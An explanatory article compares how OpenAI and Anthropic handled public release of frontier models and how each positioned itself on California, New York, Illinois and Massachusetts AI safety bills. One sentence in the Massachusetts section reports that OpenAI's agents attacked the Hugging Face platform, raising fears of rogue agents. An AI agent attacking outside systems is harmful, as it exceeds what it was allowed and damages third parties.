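# OpenAI and Anthropic on public access and regulation of frontier AI

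## The two companies and their early release decisions, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are San Francisco companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Both build what the industry calls frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A Reuters report that Inside Retail republished in June 2026 described OpenAI as earning much of its revenue from consumers who pay for ChatGPT, and Anthropic as having long focused on business customers. Reuters also reported that OpenAI was moving staff and money toward business software and coding tools. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS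 News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing in June.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose board was bound to serve its mission rather than investors. In November 2023 that board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned within days. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against investors' returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Part of its board is elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside experts who own no shares in the company. When the journalist Billy Perrigo profiled Anthropic for TIME in 2024, in *Inside Anthropic,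 the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, the trust chose one in five directors, and its share was due to rise to three in five that November. Perrigo judged that power still lay with a small and unaccountable group.

Arguments about the two companies often confuse two separate questions. The access question is who may use a model: the public, paying customers, vetted specialists, or nobody outside the company. The regulation question is what the law should require of the company that made it. A company's position on one does not determine its position on the other. In 2019 OpenAI refused to publish its best language model but proposed no legal duties for developers in its announcement. It suggested that governments monitor the technology more systematically and that politicians consider penalties for misuse. In the 2026 essay *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub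 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that everyone should have as much AI as they need and also called for an international organization that could make it possible to slow frontier development.

Between 2019 and 2022 the two companies made three decisions about access that still color the debate.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could often continue it coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model,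 the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing, and automated production of abusive or faked social media posts.

OpenAI made a fairly modest case for withholding the model. It conceded that some other researchers could reproduce it, but hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to give the field longer to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

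Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers reacted largely negatively, with some considering the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they release.

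In May OpenAI moved from refusing release to what it called staged release, which meant making a model available in steps, to more people or in larger versions, while watching for harm. It released a new size about every three months and gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger models.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released or shared alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
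| May | 355 million | A dataset of GPT-2's outputs; early access to the two larger models for partners |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 despite its delayed release. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI in adopting staged releases. But Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, tweeted that he had made his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

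Meanwhile the partners tested how dangerous the model might be. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. A center at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI decided to release the full model partly because the last increase in size made little difference to readers, who rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. It published the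 full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI researchers returned to the subject in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They saw much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release, fewer experiments later, and no successful deployment. The discussion tracked media coverage, much of which OpenAI had drawn by refusing to publish. The researchers also consulted professional analysts about state-backed hackers. The analysts saw no change in those groups' operations and thought nobody had convincingly shown that language models were better than existing ways of generating text.

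This was OpenAI's assessment of its own work, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Still, the full model had been public for about half a year by then, so the delay probably does not explain the apparent lack of misuse. More likely, GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth using for fraud. The staged release held up better than the prediction of misuse. OpenAI argued in its technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that staging left time to weigh risks and benefits as models grew, and MIT Technology Review noted the company's conclusion that both staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating.

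### The founders' departure

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. They were partly responsible for both OpenAI's caution in 2019 and the speed that followed. The group that became Anthropic's founding team helped work out the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. It then led the training of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights (its trained parameters). It sold access through an API, which lets customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. The model stays on those servers, and the company can cut off a user who abuses it.

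On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, was leaving. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" for years to come, and the company expected the departing group's project to focus more on research and less on products. According to Perrigo, Amodei left with six senior colleagues, they founded Anthropic early in 2021, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them.

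Amodei gave a sharper account in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic's founders believed that scaling would work and would have enormous consequences for the economy and national security, and that a technology so important and unpredictable had to be built with great care. He recalled that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that the founders "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously" when it came to care.

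Years of quarrels over power and credit, as well as disagreements about safety, lay behind Dario Amodei's split with OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Jin (2026), republished by To Vima and based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. Amodei fought to keep Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the language-model project. He believed Altman had made him and others promises that could not all be kept. In 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied, and the meeting ended in shouting. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling useful products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of the technology. He thought the ideal company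 would be three parts public good to one part market.

According to the same investigation, in 2016, in the San Francisco group house where the Amodeis lived, Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman later came to see this disagreement as evidence of a basic difference between the two companies. This neat account is Brockman's interpretation after a decade of rivalry, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public voices on AI's effects.

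### Claude held back, ChatGPT released

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and did not release it. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026, according to NDTV, that the founders had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic was worried mainly about how competitors would respond once they saw the model, whereas OpenAI's concern with GPT-2 in 2019 had been what users would do with it.

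Anthropic published its first long explanation in March 2023, the month Claude went on sale. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it had put safety research ahead of deployment and had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has put the delay at roughly six months. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and it has greatly helped the company's reputation. But Perrigo thought the decision to wait had probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei, who suspected the decision was right, told him "it's not totally clear-cut".

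OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The chatbot was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI had refined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes complied with harmful requests despite the company's efforts. OpenAI presented the launch as the latest step in "iterative deployment", its strategy of releasing successive models to the public so that society and the company learn from use. It hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about.

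According to the Reuters report, four people familiar with the matter recalled that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and ordered a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If that account is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not prevent a race, and the chatbot's existence helped start one. The rumors brought OpenAI's release forward by perhaps only four months, since the company already had the underlying model and two teams working on assistants.

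Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to spread so quickly. The Atlantic, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know it had launched. Staff who did know bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Learning by release depends on taking steps of a manageable size, and the company misjudged the size of this one by at least a factor of ten.

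### OpenAI's strategy in its own documents

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 states that the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of the technology because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also pledged that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns.

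In its Charter, OpenAI promises that everyone will benefit, but not that everyone may use the models. A company could in principle fulfill that promise while keeping the model to itself.

By 2026 access had become the central issue. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". On this view, wide access is itself a safeguard because it keeps power from becoming concentrated. But Altman also named resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's new risks, as a principle alongside empowerment. One such risk he gave was models that make it easier to create a pathogen. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival laboratories on serious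 safety problems before going further, and conceded that the company might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The principles therefore allow OpenAI to withhold a model, but they do not specify what evidence would lead it to do so.

Altman also called the 2019 nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but wrote that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he counted among the most important things the company had figured out. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning behind that strategy in more detail. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, it could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one, and the only sensible approach would be to treat each model with more caution than it seemed to need, as with GPT-2. The company now expects a continuous series of gradually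 more useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next model safe is to watch how people use the current one.

The case for learning from public releases depends heavily on whether progress is gradual. OpenAI called ChatGPT a Rorschach test in which people who expected sudden advances saw a setback for safety and people who expected gradual ones saw a chance to learn. Even if progress is gradual, society cannot learn from a release that helps someone start an epidemic the way it can learn and recover from a wave of spam. OpenAI allowed for this, writing that where risks become unacceptable it might test a model in a secure setting or limit it to trusted users.

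### Anthropic's case for building what it worries about

Anthropic's founding argument starts from the premise that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic concluded that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models. It argued that some of the worst problems may only appear in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how a method's performance changes with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will probably take large models to prove it.

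Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If safety proved easy, its work would mostly speed up the benefits of AI. If safety proved difficult but achievable, the company hoped to find the methods and spread them. If it proved close to impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could stop dangerous systems from being built.

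Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. He wrote that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always take an interest.

The obvious objection to Anthropic is that another frontier laboratory means another competitor, so the company speeds up what it warns about. The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, was unpersuaded by the founding essay for this reason. He complained that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed a real defense. Anthropic's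 history gives the objection some support. Its founders had built GPT-3 before they left OpenAI. Anthropic's reason for releasing Claude in 2023 was that other public models had nearly caught up with it, but that reason no longer fit by March 2024, when Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model anyone could buy.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, calling it a difficult trade-off. It had to avoid hastening dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a leading company does more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He argued that the field would advance anyway, with authoritarian states taking part, and that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The best early example is its decision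 to hold back the first Claude, but the race it hoped to avoid started within months. One small company's silence was a weak test of the strategy, so this does not refute it, but it does suggest that restraint by a single laboratory achieves little unless rivals also hold back or the law requires them to.

### What a safety framework is

Both companies later published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them, including when to hold it back. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI followed the same year with its Preparedness Framework, which ranks risks by levels such as "high" and "critical". Both companies have since revised their rules. Anthropic's early version borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations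 in 2025 that a model at AI Safety Level 2 posed risks comparable to those of other technologies. A model reached Level 3 if it could guide an unskilled person through work on, for example, a biological weapon that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. He said this might raise the number of people able to do such harm from tens of thousands to tens of millions. At Level 3, Anthropic had to add safeguards so that the model would refuse to help, and tighten security to prevent its theft.

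In 2023 a framework of this kind was a rule about access that a company imposed on itself and no regulator enforced. Amodei hoped it would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding law. Some critics suspected the calls for law were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the established companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei flatly rejected that. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, did not think the policies were bad, but he told Perrigo that the companies had set up "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He thought governments now had to build rules around the policies so that the companies would not be setting their own thresholds.

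## State bills on frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the first binding American rules came from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law, and the Massachusetts Senate has passed a stricter bill that is stuck in negotiations with the House. The common summary that Anthropic supports regulation and OpenAI opposes it is roughly right for California's first bill, although Anthropic's support was weak, and for the most demanding part of the Massachusetts bill. It does not accurately describe most of what happened in between.

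### California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, a level that probably no model then on sale had reached. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, it would also have required a yearly outside audit. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used in training.

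OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and founders out of California. Kwon wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", especially on national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision of the bill, and that leaving California would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any company doing business there. He agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill.

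In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. Its main objection was that the state could punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that the science of AI safety was young and that officials who wrote detailed standards so early would probably get them wrong. It preferred deterrence, with companies writing their own safety plans. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider how good the company's plan had been when deciding liability. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

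Wiener accepted many of these changes in mid-August. He removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The amendments weakened the bill and gave Anthropic most of what it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying. He did not endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it.

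SB 1047 passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. A later opinion column, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, faulted the bill for basing liability on "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". Anthropic had made a similar argument in July 2024, but it wanted to fix the bill, while the columnist was glad that it failed.

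### California's SB 53, 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that the state begin with transparency. Wiener wrote their approach into SB 53. The new bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticized, but required much less of the companies above it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require audits or make developers liable for the harm their models do.

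Legislators softened the bill further before the final vote. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Instead, companies send summaries of these assessments to the emergency office, which keeps them confidential.

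Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. It preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules, but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress to agree on one. It also pointed out that the bill would write into law what Anthropic and several competitors already did voluntarily. Without a legal requirement, it argued, laboratories with more powerful models might scale back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Compliance would therefore require little change from Anthropic, and its rivals would have to follow the same practices. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill.

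OpenAI's letter to Newsom of 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Lehane argued that federal testers could do work "that a state simply cannot do", because some of it depends on sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality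 Act, and suggested that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while their American competitors struggled with inconsistent ones.

Lehane's point about expertise was reasonable, but SB 53 was meant to get developers to publish what they were doing, and it did not require California to test any models. Companies that sign the EU code report mainly to European officials, and an agreement with CAISI was voluntary. If Newsom had accepted the proposal in full, OpenAI could have met its obligations in California without telling Californians much.

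Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his earlier veto. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by allowing the emergency office to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI welcomed this as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Speaking for Anthropic, Jack Clark praised the law for requiring transparency without dictating technical methods, and he too called for a federal standard. Gizmodo later wrote that OpenAI had "ultimately endorsed" the law, and by September 2026 OpenAI was listing SB 53 among the bills it had supported.

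### New York's RAISE Act, 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still before California's. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), the RAISE Act would have required large developers to have a safety policy in place before deploying a frontier model. The policy had to address critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to more than 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by large-scale weapons or by AI committing crimes. The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

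Of the two companies, Anthropic was the early critic of the bill. Clark wrote in June that Anthropic had not taken an official position, but that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical infractions, which would endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, replied that this criticism was mistaken because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. The bill's spending threshold supports Gounardes on small companies, but Clark's complaint about the size of the fines was harder to dismiss.

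Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Both companies welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted Congress to set a national standard. For OpenAI, the act also began a strategy that Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called "reverse federalism", in which states would pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopted the common core. In Lehane's view, New York showed that a second state could follow California.

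### The Illinois bills, 2026

In Illinois, the companies initially backed bills that differed on liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, with OpenAI's support. Under its central provision, which PPC Land described as a liability shield, a developer would not be responsible for "critical harms" caused by its model if it met two conditions, one of which was that it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had only been careless might therefore have avoided paying for a disaster. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had shifted from mostly resisting restrictive bills to promoting one that critics found unusually permissive.

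Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Fortune (2026) reported that this bill would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan, and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability in a state that had led on AI regulation.

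When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic wanted the state to wait until harm had occurred before acting, and to rely on the threat of liability to make companies careful. SB 3444 would have made that threat much weaker. The case for a liability shield is that no developer can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and that offering legal protection in return for meeting fixed conditions gives companies a clear reason to meet them. But the companies that build these models are best placed to prevent a disaster, and if they do not pay for one caused by their own carelessness, victims and taxpayers will.

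Illinois legislators settled on another bill, SB 315, which became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. They passed it in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of severe harm.

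Unlike California and New York, Illinois required a yearly audit by an independent third party. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, praised this requirement in a Daily Herald guest column, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, writing that the state would "not have to rely on companies simply asserting that they have complied". Auditors must have technical expertise and no financial conflicts, and developers cannot tie auditors' pay to the outcome. State officials receive the findings, and the public gets a high-level summary. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2029, officials must report each year on incidents and recommend updates to the law. O'Leary did not argue for a liability shield. OpenAI, which had backed SB 3444 in the spring, was now recommending the Illinois law to other states, Congress and the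 White House.

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement of mandatory audits. Calvin works for Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor SB 53 and has often clashed with the company. Politico also described the wider plan to get a "critical mass" of states to pass safety laws the industry could accept while federal legislation was stalled. OpenAI may well have changed its mind about audits, but it also had a practical reason to support the Illinois bill, because a law it could accept there would serve as the model for the next state.

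### The Massachusetts bill, 2026

On 24 July, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million borrowing package for economic development that included rules for frontier AI, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Ryan (2026) noted in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that no other state had required independent reviews of a model's catastrophic risks. The reviews would cover disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

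The details are in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered the day before. It would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models they have released and any materially more capable models they use internally, so the public would learn about systems whose assessments stay confidential in California. The amendment also provides for two kinds of outside check.

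| | Audit | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Once a year | At least every 120 days, and after each risk report |
| Main question | Has the developer complied with its framework and disclosure duties? | How much catastrophic risk do the developer's models pose? |
| Access | Unredacted versions of published documents and other necessary materials | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions |
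| What the outsider judges | Compliance, deviations and internal controls | Each type of risk, the models' ability to automate AI research, and whether the developer's own report is sound |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A redacted report, which the evaluator publishes |

The audit is close to what Illinois already requires. The evaluation goes much further, because an outsider can conclude that a model is dangerous even if the company followed all of its own rules.

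Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and reassembling the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared.

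OpenAI wrote on 18 and 19 August to the legislative committee negotiating the final Massachusetts bill and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored its AI provisions, urging them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarized reporting by The Information. Google also opposed the independent evaluations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that safety groups sided with Anthropic, and that worry about rogue agents was growing after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

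The amendment could delay releases only indirectly, which weakens OpenAI's warning about delay. It does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reported that the state could not use the findings to halt development. However, staff would have to spend time helping evaluators at least three times a year, and a company might hesitate to release a model shortly before a critical report came out. Security is a more serious concern, since outsiders would regularly get access to the models that thieves would most like to steal. The amendment tries to address this by letting developers insist on reviews at their own premises and forbid evaluators to copy or remove material.

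Lehane had warned in July that states should not "conduct highly technical reviews" better left to federal experts. That objection applies only in part to Massachusetts, which would leave the testing to private evaluators. The attorney general would set standards for their qualifications and look into licensing them. Few organizations can do this work, so the amendment offers funding to new ones. Evaluations could become mandatory from 1 January 2027, possibly before the standards are ready, because the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to produce them. Unless someone else provides the money, developers would pay the evaluators who judge them, which gives an evaluator hoping for repeat business a reason to be lenient. The amendment bars developers from tying payment to the result. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026)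 reports that Anthropic's own policy proposals go further by including random assignment of assessors.

OpenAI shifted its position somewhat in September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts". The bill contains both audits and evaluations, and he endorsed only the audits. He still preferred Congress to require technical assessments, so that one set of standards would govern who the assessors are and how they handle sensitive information.

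Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the bill was still in negotiation in early December. The House had passed its version of the package on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, with no rules for frontier AI, and six negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. It will expire unless they agree on a text and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reported in November that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills in time. On 3 December, according to Mendelsohn, the House's budget chief also thought some might fail, while the Senate's was optimistic. A disagreement about housing or taxes could easily stop the bill, which would be the first American mandate for independent evaluations,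 from passing. If it does pass, Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would still have to sign it.

### The reasons each company gave

Both companies ended up supporting all three laws that states enacted. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm for regulation, because a company that already publishes a safety framework has to change little under a law that requires one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Better evidence comes from the companies' responses to provisions that would have changed what they do, such as the enforcement powers in SB 1047 and the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. OpenAI resisted both, while Anthropic resisted the enforcement powers and supported the evaluations.

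Anthropic explains that difference by saying that rules should follow evidence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that lawmakers should start with transparency, because disclosure would show what kind of risks existed and how serious they were, and later laws could then target them precisely. The Massachusetts bill fits this sequence fairly well. It comes after two years of published frameworks and model reports, and it requires developers to submit to an evaluation but doesn't specify which tests evaluators must run. A less generous reading is that Anthropic objected to detailed rules when it was smaller and further from the frontier, and became more open to them once it could easily afford to comply.

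OpenAI's most consistent argument has been against a patchwork of state laws. Kwon made it against SB 1047, Lehane made it to Newsom, and Fowler repeated it in Massachusetts. In the strong version, from the Bloomberg Government column, companies face 50 different safety standards and report to as many agencies. That would be a burden if states disagreed about deadlines and definitions, but the argument is less convincing against a single strict state, because a developer could carry out one evaluation for Massachusetts and publish it everywhere. The column's better objection was that California could in effect dictate AI policy for the rest of the country. If Massachusetts required evaluations, legislators representing 7 million people would be setting a national rule, and Lehane has argued that states should not be making national security decisions for everyone else.

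Anthropic has also said that it wants a national standard, so the two companies differ mainly over what states should do until there is one. OpenAI wants states to adopt the same few requirements. Anthropic accepts individual states going further, and according to Pielemeier and colleagues, it opposes any federal law that would override state laws without at least matching its own proposals.

OpenAI has broadened the common requirements it supports. In 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks, and a year later it praised mandatory audits in Illinois. On 9 September 2026 Lehane endorsed four more California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. One of them, SB 813, would create a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, a task similar to the one Massachusetts would give its attorney general. Lehane acknowledged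 that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and wrote that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

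## Federal preemption and election spending

Congress could settle the argument among the states by overriding their laws, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, a federal law takes precedence over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to make or enforce their own laws on a subject. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. In most industries, a ceiling replaces state rules with federal ones. But Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI, so if it simply preempted the acts in California, New York and Illinois, developers would be bound by little beyond ordinary liability law and their own promises.

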